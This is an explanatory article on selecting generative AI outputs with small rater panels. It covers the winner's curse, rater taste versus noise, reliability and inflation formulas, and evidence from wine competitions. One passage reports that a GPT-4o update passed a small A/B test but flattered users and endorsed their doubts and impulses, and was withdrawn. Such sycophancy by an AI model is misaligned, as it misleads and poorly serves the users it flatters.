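# Overfitting to small rater panels when generated outputs are selected by tournament

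## What panel selection is and why its winner disappoints

In panel selection, a generative AI system produces a batch of outputs, a handful of people rate or compare them, and the organiser uses the winner. The method is cheap, and the winner is usually better than an output drawn at random. But people outside the panel tend to like the winner less than its score suggests, even when the raters were honest, careful and fairly typical of the public.

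Suppose a city bus company wants a new slogan. It asks a language model for sixteen, and five employees rate each one from 1 to 10. The sixteen slogans are the candidates, the five employees are the panel, and the passengers who will read the slogan are the target audience. The company averages the five ratings for each slogan. The average across all sixteen is 6.0, and the company puts the top slogan, which has an average of 7.8, on its buses.

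This is best-of-n, which means generating n candidates (here sixteen) and keeping the one with the highest score. The company could also have run a bracket, or single-elimination tournament. The slogans meet in pairs, the five employees vote on each pair, and the loser drops out, until one slogan is left after four rounds. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, run brackets like this with AI models as the judges. They like the format partly because it is short, always taking one match fewer than there are candidates, so fifteen here. They also think comparing is easier than grading, much as it is easier for an optometrist's patient to say which of two lenses is better than to name the right prescription. A bracket gives its winner a string of victories instead of an average, but both tend to overstate how good the winner is, because a slogan that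 survives four votes has generally had some luck with its opponents and its voters.

### Where people select this way

Selection has become common because generating text has become so easy. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes this change in advertising, where marketers can now get as many versions of a text as they want and the hard part is finding out which is good. For *Recontextualizing Famous Quotes for Brand Slogan Generation* (2026), for example, researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and showed them four generated slogans at a time. Participants picked the one that caught their attention first and the one that best suited a described type of customer.

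With images and video, the number of candidates gets much larger while the panels stay small. According to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad* (2025), five specialists sorted through more than 70,000 generated clips in thirty days to make one advertisement. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company moved away from AI-generated holiday advertising a year later, after a backlash. Critics objected to the use of generative AI at all, so choosing different clips could not have helped.

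Prompts, the instructions given to a language model, can also be candidates. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) selects them with a panel of one user. In each round, the user sees the responses to two prompts and says which is better. A neural network learns to predict the user's preferences, and after enough rounds the program returns the prompt with the highest predicted score.

AI companies also select among versions of the models themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test that compared an update to GPT-4o with the existing version on a small number of users. Those users seemed to like the update, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days, because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company concluded that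 its tests had lacked the right signals. The episode illustrates a launch based on a small group's approval, but it is a poor example of bad luck in a small sample, since a much larger test with the same signals might have given the same result.

### What goes into a rating

Take a single number from the bus company's spreadsheet. One of the five employees, a dispatcher, gave the winning slogan a 9.

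If the company could have asked every passenger, that slogan would have averaged 6.7. This is its true quality, which here means only the average rating across the whole target audience. A copywriter might still dislike a slogan with high true quality.

The dispatcher likes puns, though, and the slogan is a pun, so on an ordinary day he would give it an 8. The extra 1.3 points are rater taste, which is how much more (or less) a person has a lasting liking for a particular output than the target audience does on average. The remaining point of his score is rating noise, which is whatever would change if the same person judged the same thing again. He happened to read the slogan straight after the worst of the sixteen, and on another afternoon he would have marked it lower.

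A rater who marks everything a point too high distorts the choice less, because all sixteen slogans rise together and their order doesn't change. The company should still be careful about comparing its scores with anyone else's.

The spreadsheet records a 9 where the passengers would have given a 6.7, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the dispatcher's taste and how much from noise. If he rated the slogan on twenty different days, without remembering his earlier answers, the noise would cancel out and his average would settle near 8. More ratings from him would not bring that average down to 6.7, because his taste would still affect every one, so the company has to ask somebody else to discover that 8 is too high.

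*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compares averaging repeated guesses from one person with averaging single guesses from different people. It uses 1.2 million guesses made over three years by visitors to a Dutch casino chain, who estimated how many objects were in a large transparent container. Many visitors guessed several times. Averaging one person's guesses helped a little, but with the effect of learning removed, even an unlimited number of them would have done only about as well as the average of one and a half people. This is because repetition cancels only a person's random error. Someone who tends to guess too low will keep doing so, and in these data such lasting biases varied about twice as much as the random errors did.

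The bus company wants to know what passengers will think, and the dispatcher's fondness for puns skews its estimate just as a miscount would skew a guess about a container. The fondness is not a mistake, since taste has no right answer as the guess does, but that makes no practical difference to the company.

Studies of people's likes and impressions also find both noise and private taste. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners rated the same recordings twice, and their two sets of ratings had a moderate average correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the variation that was stable over time, depending on the style of singing or speech. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62 with the same person's second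 ratings and 0.37 with other people's. Noise accounts for the shortfall from 1 to 0.62, and private taste for most of the further drop to 0.37.

Consistent ratings can therefore mislead. If the five employees rated the slogans every Monday for a year, their averages would become extremely stable, but they would still measure only what those five people like. Machine-learning researchers say a model overfits when it matches the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. A slogan that has won by suiting the quirks of five people has the same defect.

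Adding more colleagues is better than asking the same five again, but may not be enough if the whole office shares an enthusiasm that passengers lack. Held-out raters, members of the target audience who took no part in the selection, can expose rater taste.

### Why the top score is usually too high

The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest of several estimates to be an overestimate. It occurs even when the panel is unbiased.

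Imagine that the ratings are perfectly fair on average, so that the panel overrates some slogans, underrates others, and the errors cancel over the full sixteen. The company does not put an average slogan on its buses. It takes the one at the top, and the top of the list is where the overrated slogans collect. To beat fifteen rivals it helps to be good, and it also helps to have caught the dispatcher in a cheerful mood and to have drawn a panel with three pun-lovers in it. The typical winner has had some of each advantage. A truly excellent slogan that met a sour panel is probably sitting in fourth place. (The same reasoning runs the other way at the bottom of the list, where the last slogan is probably not quite as bad as its score.)

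*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, for decisions in general, anyone who takes a set of value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate was unbiased before the choice. In the paper's example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is still 0.85 on average, all of which is error. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the same warning about the most successful of several treatments and about the machine-learning model that performs best on the available data.

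In the slogan survey on Prolific, for example, the winning margin was small. When participants chose the slogan that best suited the customer, the leading generation method took 61 of 200 choices, while an even split among the four methods would have given each 50. If every participant had chosen at random, at least one method would still have reached 61 about one time in six. The leading method may well be the best of the four, but it would probably take fewer than 61 of 200 choices with other people.

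Suppose the bus company's five employees rate the winning slogan again a month later, having forgotten their first answers. Its average might fall from 7.8 to 7.2 because they are no longer in the moods that happened to favour it. The score is still too high because the slogan contains a pun and some of the panel love puns. Passengers rate it 6.7. An organiser who stopped after the employees' second round would have removed about half of the overestimate, and might reasonably but wrongly believe that the new score was reliable.

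The winner's score is too high on average over many selections, but a particular winner can be underrated, and its score alone is not enough to tell whether it is. The expected overestimate grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of raters. It is largest when the candidates are nearly equal in quality, because luck then almost entirely determines which one wins.

### A better slogan and a worse number

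The winning slogan scored 1.8 points above the average of the sixteen. If passengers, like the panel, would give the sixteen an average of 6.0, this lead has two parts. The slogan's true quality of 6.7 is 0.7 above the average true quality of the candidates, and this is the selection gain, the real improvement from choosing the winner. The remaining 1.1 points are inflation, the winner's score from the panel that chose it minus its true quality.

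People who disagree about whether panel selection "works" often mean different halves of that sum. If the winner's score falls sharply with new raters, that shows inflation, but the selection gain may still be substantial.

Selection should bring some gain as long as the panel's likes overlap with the audience's, because a high rating is then at least weak evidence of a good candidate. Direct tests on new people are harder to find. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports one from a study of political persuasion. Some readers saw a message drawn at random from a pool written by an early OpenAI language model. Others saw a message that an earlier participant had picked as the most persuasive of five. Across two experiments, on a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, the picked messages moved readers' support by 0.94 points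 more on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 1.88, so the difference could be due to chance.

That is thin evidence, but the selection was also very weak, because one person chose among five messages and had to guess what would persuade a stranger. In the smoking-ban experiment, only people who already leaned towards the ban could choose, which made them an odd panel for a message aimed at the unconvinced. A gain of nearly one point is also not negligible when the unselected messages moved readers by only 3.6 points in one experiment and 1.8 in the other.

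Inflation is easier to demonstrate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines it in the same way, but with test questions in place of people. In the experiments, AI systems rewrote their own instructions over many rounds and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

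The winner's inflated score is not a reason to pick a different slogan. The runner-up is probably overrated too, and if the same five raters scored all sixteen slogans, nothing in the spreadsheet suggests that it would do better. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the quality of the choice from the accuracy of the score by using regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the truly best one. If the best of the sixteen slogans has a true quality of 7.1 and the chosen one has 6.7, the company's regret is 0.4. Regret depends only on which slogan the company picks, not on its score, and in the paper's analysis, picking the top scorer does well by this measure.

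The panel's rating causes harm when someone bases a further decision on it. Berman and colleagues discuss the common situation in which a new option might replace one already in use. Suppose the bus company's old slogan has a rating of 7.0 from a large survey of passengers. The new slogan looks better because the panel rated it 7.8, so the company pays to repaint its fleet with a slogan that its passengers like less.

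## Measuring how far the raters agree

Before the bus company trusts a winner, it can run a small trial to find out how far its raters agree. All five employees rate all sixteen slogans, each working alone and in a different random order, and later they rate eight of the slogans again. If the trial uses the slogans the company means to choose from, the first round of ratings can also help it choose.

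Ratings differ because of the slogan's true quality, the rater's leniency (how generously that person marks everything), rater taste, and rating noise. Statisticians measure the size of each influence by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of unrelated influences add up to the total variance.

### Separating taste from noise

The company starts with the slogans that employees rated twice. For each pair of ratings, it subtracts the first from the second and squares the difference. Suppose the squares average 2. Each difference contains the noise from two ratings, so the company halves this average and estimates the noise variance of a single rating at 1.

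Leniency is easy to see in the raters' averages. If the accountant's sixteen ratings average 7 and the dispatcher's average 5, the accountant is more lenient. That does no harm here, but if she had rated only eight of the slogans, those eight would have had an unfair advantage.

Next, the company calculates how far each of the eighty first-round ratings is from the value predicted by the rater's average and the slogan's average together. It squares these differences, adds them up and divides by 60. (The divisor is one less than the number of slogans, 15, times one less than the number of raters, 4, because the averages came from the same data.) Suppose the result is 3.25. This is the combined variance of taste and noise. Noise accounts for 1, so the variance of taste is 2.25.

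The remaining quantity to estimate is the variance of true quality. Suppose the sixteen slogan averages have a variance of 1.65. Taste and noise have a combined variance of 3.25, which averaging over five raters reduces to 0.65, so the variance of true quality is 1.65 − 0.65 = 1. A slogan's true quality therefore typically differs from the average by about 1 point on the rating scale, while a rater's taste typically moves a rating by 1.5 points and noise moves it by 1.

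Without the second round, the company could not divide the 3.25 between taste and noise. For the same reason, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces twice, a week apart. The delay matters even more with slogans, because an employee who remembers a slogan may repeat the old rating to look consistent, and the company will then mistake noise for taste.

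Sixteen slogans are rather few for such a trial. The estimate of 1 for true quality would have a standard error of about 0.6, so the real figure could easily be 0.5 or 1.5. Sixty slogans would halve the error.

The trial also measures agreement only among the kind of people who take part. If everyone in the office likes puns, the calculation will count that shared taste as quality. A company that wants to know what passengers like should recruit passengers as raters. The rest of the example assumes that the raters are a fair sample of passengers.

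### How reliable an average is

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across candidates that comes from true quality. When m raters each rate everything once, the reliability of their average is

Q / (Q + (T + N) / m)

where Q, T and N are the variances of true quality, taste and noise. For the bus company, one rater gives 1 / (1 + 3.25), or about 0.24. Five raters give 0.61.

*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic ratings, describes reliability another way, as the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of raters of the same size. If the bus company recruited two panels of five, the correlation between their averages would be about 0.61, and they would often choose different winners. The other 39% of the variance is taste and noise, which inflate the winner's score.

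Leder and colleagues' data allow a comparison with real tastes. For paintings, they put the variance of shared liking, which corresponds to true quality, at 0.46, taste at 1.34 and noise at 0.65. For faces the figures were 1.18, 0.68 and 0.48. The formula then gives these reliabilities:

| Raters | Running example | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
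| 15 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The bus company's slogans are therefore a little easier to agree on than abstract art and much harder than faces. The table also shows why a reliability figure means little without the number of raters. Leder and colleagues report 0.92 for the paintings, but that figure is for ratings averaged across half of their participants. Two individual women's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2.

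The formula adds taste and noise together, so an organiser who only wants to know how many new people to recruit doesn't need a second round of ratings to separate them. The second round is useful for deciding whether to recruit new people or ask the same people again. If the bus company can afford ten ratings per slogan, ten people rating once would give a reliability of 0.75, while five people rating twice would give 0.65. Reliability with those five people would never exceed 0.69, however many times they rated.

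Reliability depends on the candidates as well as on the raters. If the language model improved and wrote sixteen slogans of nearly equal quality, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the same five people would have a reliability of 0.28. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored AI models on several aspects of their behaviour. Only one aspect had a reliability below 0.80, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on it and there was little difference left to detect. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture of well-liked and disliked paintings, so an organiser whose candidates all answer the same brief will probably find less agreement than they did.

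Asking the panel what the audience will like can reduce the variance of taste, but the panel's guesses may be wrong. Leder and colleagues gave half of their participants a similar instruction, to ignore their own preferences and rate the pictures as others would. For paintings, the variance of taste fell from 1.34 to 0.97, but noise rose, and the reliability of a single rater hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.21. The average guess about a painting had a correlation of only 0.64 with how much the other half of the participants liked it. Given the reliability of both averages, the correlation would have been about 0.9 if they had measured the same thing. The participants shared an idea of popular taste in abstract art that was partly wrong, at least about people like themselves. For faces the correlation was 0.98, so the instruction is safer where people know the audience's taste well.

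### Evidence from wine judging

Wine competitions use panels to award prizes, and they have run long enough for researchers to check them. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who had taught statistics, owned a small winery in California and became curious when his wines won at some competitions and got nothing at others.

In Hodgson's first study, published in 2008, panels of four judges at the California State Fair tasted three pours of the same wine without knowing they were the same. This is a stricter version of the second round of the bus company's trial, since the judge, the wine and the occasion all stay the same and only noise can make the scores differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* reports that over four years Hodgson found that judges often rated the same wine differently.

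Hodgson's *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009) followed 2,440 wines that had each entered more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal in at least one competition, and 84% of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other.

The 84% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wine entered in many competitions has many chances to fail, and even a good wine may do badly in one of them. More seriously, Hodgson found that wines that won gold at one competition were no more likely to win gold at another. Chance alone could easily produce the 47%. If every wine were entered in five competitions, and each competition gave gold to a random 12% of its entries, about 47% of the wines would win at least one gold.

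Robert Small, the chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's contest, told the Los Angeles Times it was "hogwash" that the results were all chance, and pointed out that his contest picks skilled judges. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger, argued that a medal from a well-run contest might mean something but still look random when Hodgson lumped it together with medals from badly run ones. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, accepted that the results do not repeat and blamed the judges' lack of training.

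Roberts has a point, because the 2009 comparison cannot separate the judges' noise from their taste, or either of them from differences between the contests' rules. More recent work suggests that the rules matter. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) shows that a score of 90 earns gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but only silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. However, differences in rules cannot explain why judges at the State Fair disagreed with themselves.

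In *William Golding and wine competitions*, Atkin defends the International Wine Challenge, which he co-chaired. He says that a small group of chairmen retaste wines after the panels have judged them, so a top winner may have been tasted six times, and he suspects that inexperienced tasters explain much of the inconsistency in America. Retasting is a good way to reduce noise, but it does less to correct for personal taste when the same few chairmen retaste every wine, because their preferences then influence all the awards.

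*Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) uses hidden repeats to divide judges' scores in much the same way as the bus company's trial. Bodington's model fits the scores far better than a purely random one, so judges do respond to the wine itself. He also shows that different wines would have won awards if the results had been based on each judge's long-run average instead of a single tasting.

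De Nicolò and Dubois propose that a competition first rescale each judge's scores to a common average and spread, and then put wines in the same class unless their scores differ by more than chance would explain. Rescaling corrects for differences in leniency, which do not cancel out at a wine competition because each jury tastes only some of the wines. But if one jury happened to receive better wines, rescaling also removes their real advantage. An organiser with sixteen slogans can avoid the problem by having everyone rate all of them.

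### Evidence from ratings of AI outputs

People disagree about AI outputs to a similar extent. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) showed 157 people two edits of the same photograph and asked which was better. The study collected 9,253 answers on 1,837 pairs, at least five per pair, and left out the one in ten that called the edits about the same. A single rater agreed with the majority of the others on 67.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For the bus company's raters, with variances of 1, 2.25 and 1 and four other raters forming the majority, the figure would be about 64%.

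The photographs in each pair differed only in their editing, which makes it harder for raters to agree than if the pictures were unrelated. But panel selection usually involves this kind of comparison, among several attempts at the same task.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, show how such disagreement can change a ranking. They asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well eight language models summed up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. The raters' average marks were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Because all three rated every output, this large difference in leniency could not affect the order of the models, but their differences in taste could. One rater strongly preferred longer strings of emojis, and another, if anything, preferred shorter ones. Leaving out each rater in turn changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku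 came first without one rater and last without another.

The usual statistical test, which compares the models sentence by sentence on the panel's average score, had hidden this. It found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, they found no significant differences between any pair. The first test shows only that these three people would probably prefer the same models on new sentences, but anyone choosing a model for the public needs to know what other people would prefer.

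Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this mistake by simulation. One of their datasets contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets of ratings from it and tested whether those ratings were enough to distinguish a simulated model that matched the human ratings from one with some of its answers scrambled. In one version, the same raters judged every conversation in the sample, as on a real panel. In the other, the program picked raters separately for each conversation, so the sample didn't preserve which ratings came from the same person.

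With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 in the first version and 0.019 in the second, which ignored the raters' identities. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.) Ignoring identities made the same amount of evidence look stronger because one person's leanings recur in everything that person rates, so a hundred ratings from one rater contain less information about the public than a hundred ratings from a hundred people. An organiser should at least record who gave each rating, since nobody can correct for the raters later without that record.

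### How many raters to use

An organiser who knows the reliability of a single rater, r, can turn the formula round. To reach a target reliability R, the number of raters needed is

R / (1 − R) × (1 − r) / r

rounded up. The bus company needs 13 raters for a reliability of 0.80 and 30 for 0.90.

*PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively AI models complete an unfinished drawing, used this method with a minimum target of 0.75. An earlier collection of human drawings had a single-rater reliability of 0.39, for which the formula gives five raters. After a pilot on the AI drawings, the researchers chose 12 ratings per drawing. In *SCRIBE*, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people judged the items out of context, and 25 to 29 in context. Because a small change in the task can roughly double the number of raters needed, running a pilot is better than reusing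 another study's number.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that their emoji ranking would need 27 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 70 to reach 0.90, and that with three raters no number of extra sentences would be enough. The second claim follows because extra sentences don't average out differences in taste between raters, but 27 and 70 are probably too low. In their data, the models' average scores differed by no more than the raters' disagreements alone would produce. The standard estimate of the real variation between the models is therefore zero, and on that estimate no panel of any size could rank them reliably.

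Other studies examine how many ratings each test item needs when comparing two AI models over many items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, conclude that even five to ten are too few for many common measures. They also found that when the total number of ratings is fixed, it can be better to have fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. Pandita and colleagues also recommend more raters per item. When they kept track of who had rated what, the best number of raters per item for one measure of error rose from 40 to 100 in the chatbot data, and from 9 to 20 in a set of social media comments.

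In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise organisers to spend their money on more items if only the majority verdict on each item matters. If the range of opinion matters, they advise using more than ten raters per item, and say that the customary one to five are often not enough.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend using only one rater per item when ranking translation systems on a fixed budget, to cover as many documents as possible. They also recommend that the same person rate every system's version of a given document, so that no system benefits from a lenient rater, and that raters share the work equally. They used professional translators who marked specific errors, and they warn that other kinds of evaluation may need a different arrangement.

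This advice suits a translation system, whose score is averaged over many documents and several raters, so one translator's odd opinion of one document has little effect. But each of the bus company's slogans is a single short text. With one rater per slogan, the reliability would be 0.24, or lower if different people rated different slogans, because differences in the raters' leniency would then affect how the slogans compare.

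## Calculating how much the winner's score is inflated

The bus company can use its trial to predict how far a winning slogan's score will exceed the slogan's true quality. It needs the number of candidates, n, and two variances from the trial. The variance of true quality, Q, is 1. The variance of the error in a slogan's average score, E, is 0.65 with five raters, where the error combines rater taste and rating noise.

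### The highest of n random draws

A random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is 0 on average. The higher of two draws averages 0.56, and the highest of sixteen averages 1.77, although only luck distinguishes one draw from another. k(n) denotes the average of the highest of n draws.

To find k(n), take any value v and let F(v) be the probability that one draw falls below it. The highest of n draws falls below v only if all of them do. If the draws are independent, the probability of that is F(v) multiplied by itself n times. A single draw, for example, has a 98% chance of falling below 2, but the highest of sixteen has only a 69% chance. Repeating this for every v gives the full distribution of the highest draw, and k(n) is the mean of that distribution. There is no exact general formula for the mean, so *Calculating The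 Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values from numerical integration, including these:

| Draws, n | Expected highest, k(n) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.07 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 64 | 2.34 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

Going from one draw to two adds 0.56, while going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.27. For very large batches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works for up to 100 million draws. The highest of 70,000 draws, about the number of clips behind Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement, would average 4.3, less than two and a half times the figure for sixteen. The simpler expression √(2 ln n) is only an upper limit and is a third too high for sixteen draws.

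### Dividing the winner's lead

A slogan's score differs from the average of the batch partly because of its true quality and partly because of error. If the two are unrelated, their variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(Q + E), which is 1.28 for the bus company. If both also follow bell curves, the scores behave like standard normal draws stretched by that amount. The winner's expected lead over the average slogan is then

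k(n) × √(Q + E)

or 1.77 × 1.28 = 2.27 points.

Some of this lead is real. With bell curves, the slogans that score a given distance above average are better than average by that distance times the reliability, Q / (Q + E). The bus company's reliability is 0.61, so slogans that score 2 points above average are truly about 1.2 points better. The same proportion holds for the winner, because once the company knows a slogan's score, learning that the other fifteen scored lower gives it no further information about that slogan's quality. (Shrinkage, a way of correcting a winner's score, relies on the same proportion.) Multiplying the expected lead by the reliability gives the selection gain, and the rest is inflation:

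selection gain = k(n) × Q / √(Q + E)

inflation = k(n) × E / √(Q + E)

With sixteen slogans and five raters, the expected gain is 1.37 points and the expected inflation is 0.89 points. The error variance of a single rating is 3.25, of which 2.25 comes from taste and the rest from noise. Taste therefore accounts for about 0.62 points of the inflation, and noise for the other 0.27.

These figures are averages over many selections, and a single selection can differ a lot from them. The slogan on the buses led by 1.8 points, of which 0.7 was gain and 1.1 was inflation, so the company was somewhat unlucky. This result is not unusual, because the inflation of individual winners has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points here. Roughly one winner in ten would be underrated.

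In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), Harrison and March defined postdecision surprise as the difference between a chosen option's actual value and the decision-maker's estimate of it. Smith and Winkler used this idea in their work on the optimizer's curse. In their simplest examples, all the options are equally good, so Q is zero and the expected disappointment is k(n) times the standard deviation of the estimates. That is 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

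Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and estimates that had a standard deviation of one. The original paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22 when the spacing was also one, but this was the result of a programming error. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54. The corrected figure is 0.21 at a spacing of two and 0.07 at three. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the original numbers, which make the disappointment appear to shrink much too quickly as the true values move further apart.

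The corrected figures also give a rough check on the inflation formula. Three true values spaced one apart have a variance of 1, and with E also at 1 the formula gives 0.60, close to the corrected figure of 0.54. With a spacing of two, it gives 0.38, well above the corrected 0.21. The formula gives higher results because it treats true qualities as random, so the best two candidates are sometimes almost tied, which cannot happen when the values are evenly spaced.

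Plant breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much they will gain by growing only their best plants. In *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses with a greedy allocation*, the expected improvement is the lead of the selected plants multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation in results that is genetic. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* calculates the heritability of an average over several plots the same way the bus company calculates the reliability of an average over several raters.

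### What a larger panel changes

With sixteen candidates, the formulas give these results for panels of different sizes:

| Raters | Apparent lead | Selection gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64 | 0.86 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 0.18 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

If the company could ask every passenger, it would always find the best of the sixteen slogans, for an average gain of 1.77 points. Three raters achieve 69% of that gain and five achieve 78%. These percentages are the square roots of the reliabilities, so a panel with mediocre reliability can still choose rather well. Going from five raters to thirty costs six times as much and adds only 0.31 points of gain, but it removes four-fifths of the inflation. A small panel can therefore pick a slogan well even though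 its scores exaggerate how good the slogan is.

The crop-trial paper treats a trial as having enough plots once heritability reaches 0.75, because further plots help less and less. For the bus company that would mean ten raters, which is sensible if it only wants a good slogan. If it also intends to publish the score, or to compare it with the old slogan's 7.0, half a point of expected inflation is still a lot.

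The winner's apparent lead falls as the panel grows, even though the chosen slogans get better. An organiser who replaced three raters with thirty would probably see a lower winning score and might conclude that the new panel was harsher or that the language model had got worse.

Extra ratings reduce the inflation more when they come from extra people. If the same five employees rated every slogan twice and the company averaged the results, the expected inflation would fall from 0.89 to 0.78. If ten people each rated every slogan once, it would fall to 0.50. Even if the five could rate each slogan so often that their noise disappeared, 0.66 points of inflation would remain. That is slightly more than the 0.62 that taste contributed when the five rated each slogan once, because a panel without noise chooses more consistently by its own tastes. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and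 Procedures in Plant Breeding* describes a similar result for crops. For a fixed number of plots, classic studies favoured planting one plot of each variety at as many locations or in as many years as possible, provided the breeder could add locations or years.

Inflation falls faster as the panel grows when the candidates differ more in true quality. When error is small compared with those differences, doubling the panel roughly halves the inflation. When the candidates are all equally good, inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size, so halving it takes four times as many raters. In Hu and Tang's experiments with self-improving AI systems, the largest set of test questions was sixteen times the size of the smallest, which should have divided the inflation by somewhere between 4 and 16. The drop they measured was roughly that large. The formulas are only a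 rough guide to those experiments, though, because the systems kept building on earlier winners.

### Candidates of nearly equal quality

Suppose a better language model writes sixteen slogans whose true quality has a variance of 0.25. With five raters, the winner's expected lead falls by about a quarter, from 2.27 to 1.68, but the gain falls by two-thirds, to 0.47, and inflation rises to 1.21. If the slogans were all equally good, the winner would still lead by 1.42 points on average, and all of that would be inflation. The size of the winner's lead is therefore poor evidence that the candidates differed much in quality.

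The company's estimate of Q is also uncertain. If the true value were 0.5, the expected gain would be 0.82, and if it were 1.5, the expected gain would be 1.81. Over the same range, inflation would fall only from 1.07 to 0.78. The company can therefore predict the inflation fairly well from a small trial, even when it can estimate the gain only roughly.

The gain and the inflation both depend on what the pictures show. Using the variances that Leder and colleagues measured, we calculate that picking the winner from sixteen abstract paintings with five raters would give a gain of 0.88 points and inflation of 0.76, so nearly half of the winner's lead would be false. For sixteen faces, the gain would be 1.75 and the inflation 0.34.

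### Dividing a budget of eighty ratings

So far the number of slogans has stayed at sixteen. But if the language model writes slogans almost for free and the company's real cost is people's time, the company can choose how to divide its ratings. Sixteen slogans with five raters take eighty ratings. The same eighty could cover fewer slogans more thoroughly or more slogans less thoroughly:

| Slogans | Raters | Apparent lead | Selection gain | Inflation |
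|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.64 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.51 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| 40 | 2 | 3.50 | 1.33 | 2.17 |
| 80 | 1 | 5.00 | 1.18 | 3.83 |

A larger batch of slogans is more likely to contain an excellent one, but with fewer raters the company is less likely to recognise it. These effects nearly cancel between eight and forty slogans, where the gain stays between 1.24 and 1.39, so the exact number matters little to a company that only wants a good slogan.

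Inflation is more than five times as high with forty slogans as with eight. The company could accept this if it ignored the winning score or had new raters score the winner again. Otherwise eight slogans and ten raters are the safer choice, though the gain is 0.15 points smaller than with the best arrangement in the table.

On average, the winner from eighty slogans and one rater would be slightly worse than the winner from eight slogans and ten raters. But if the company judged these arrangements by their winning scores, eighty slogans and one rater would seem by far the best.

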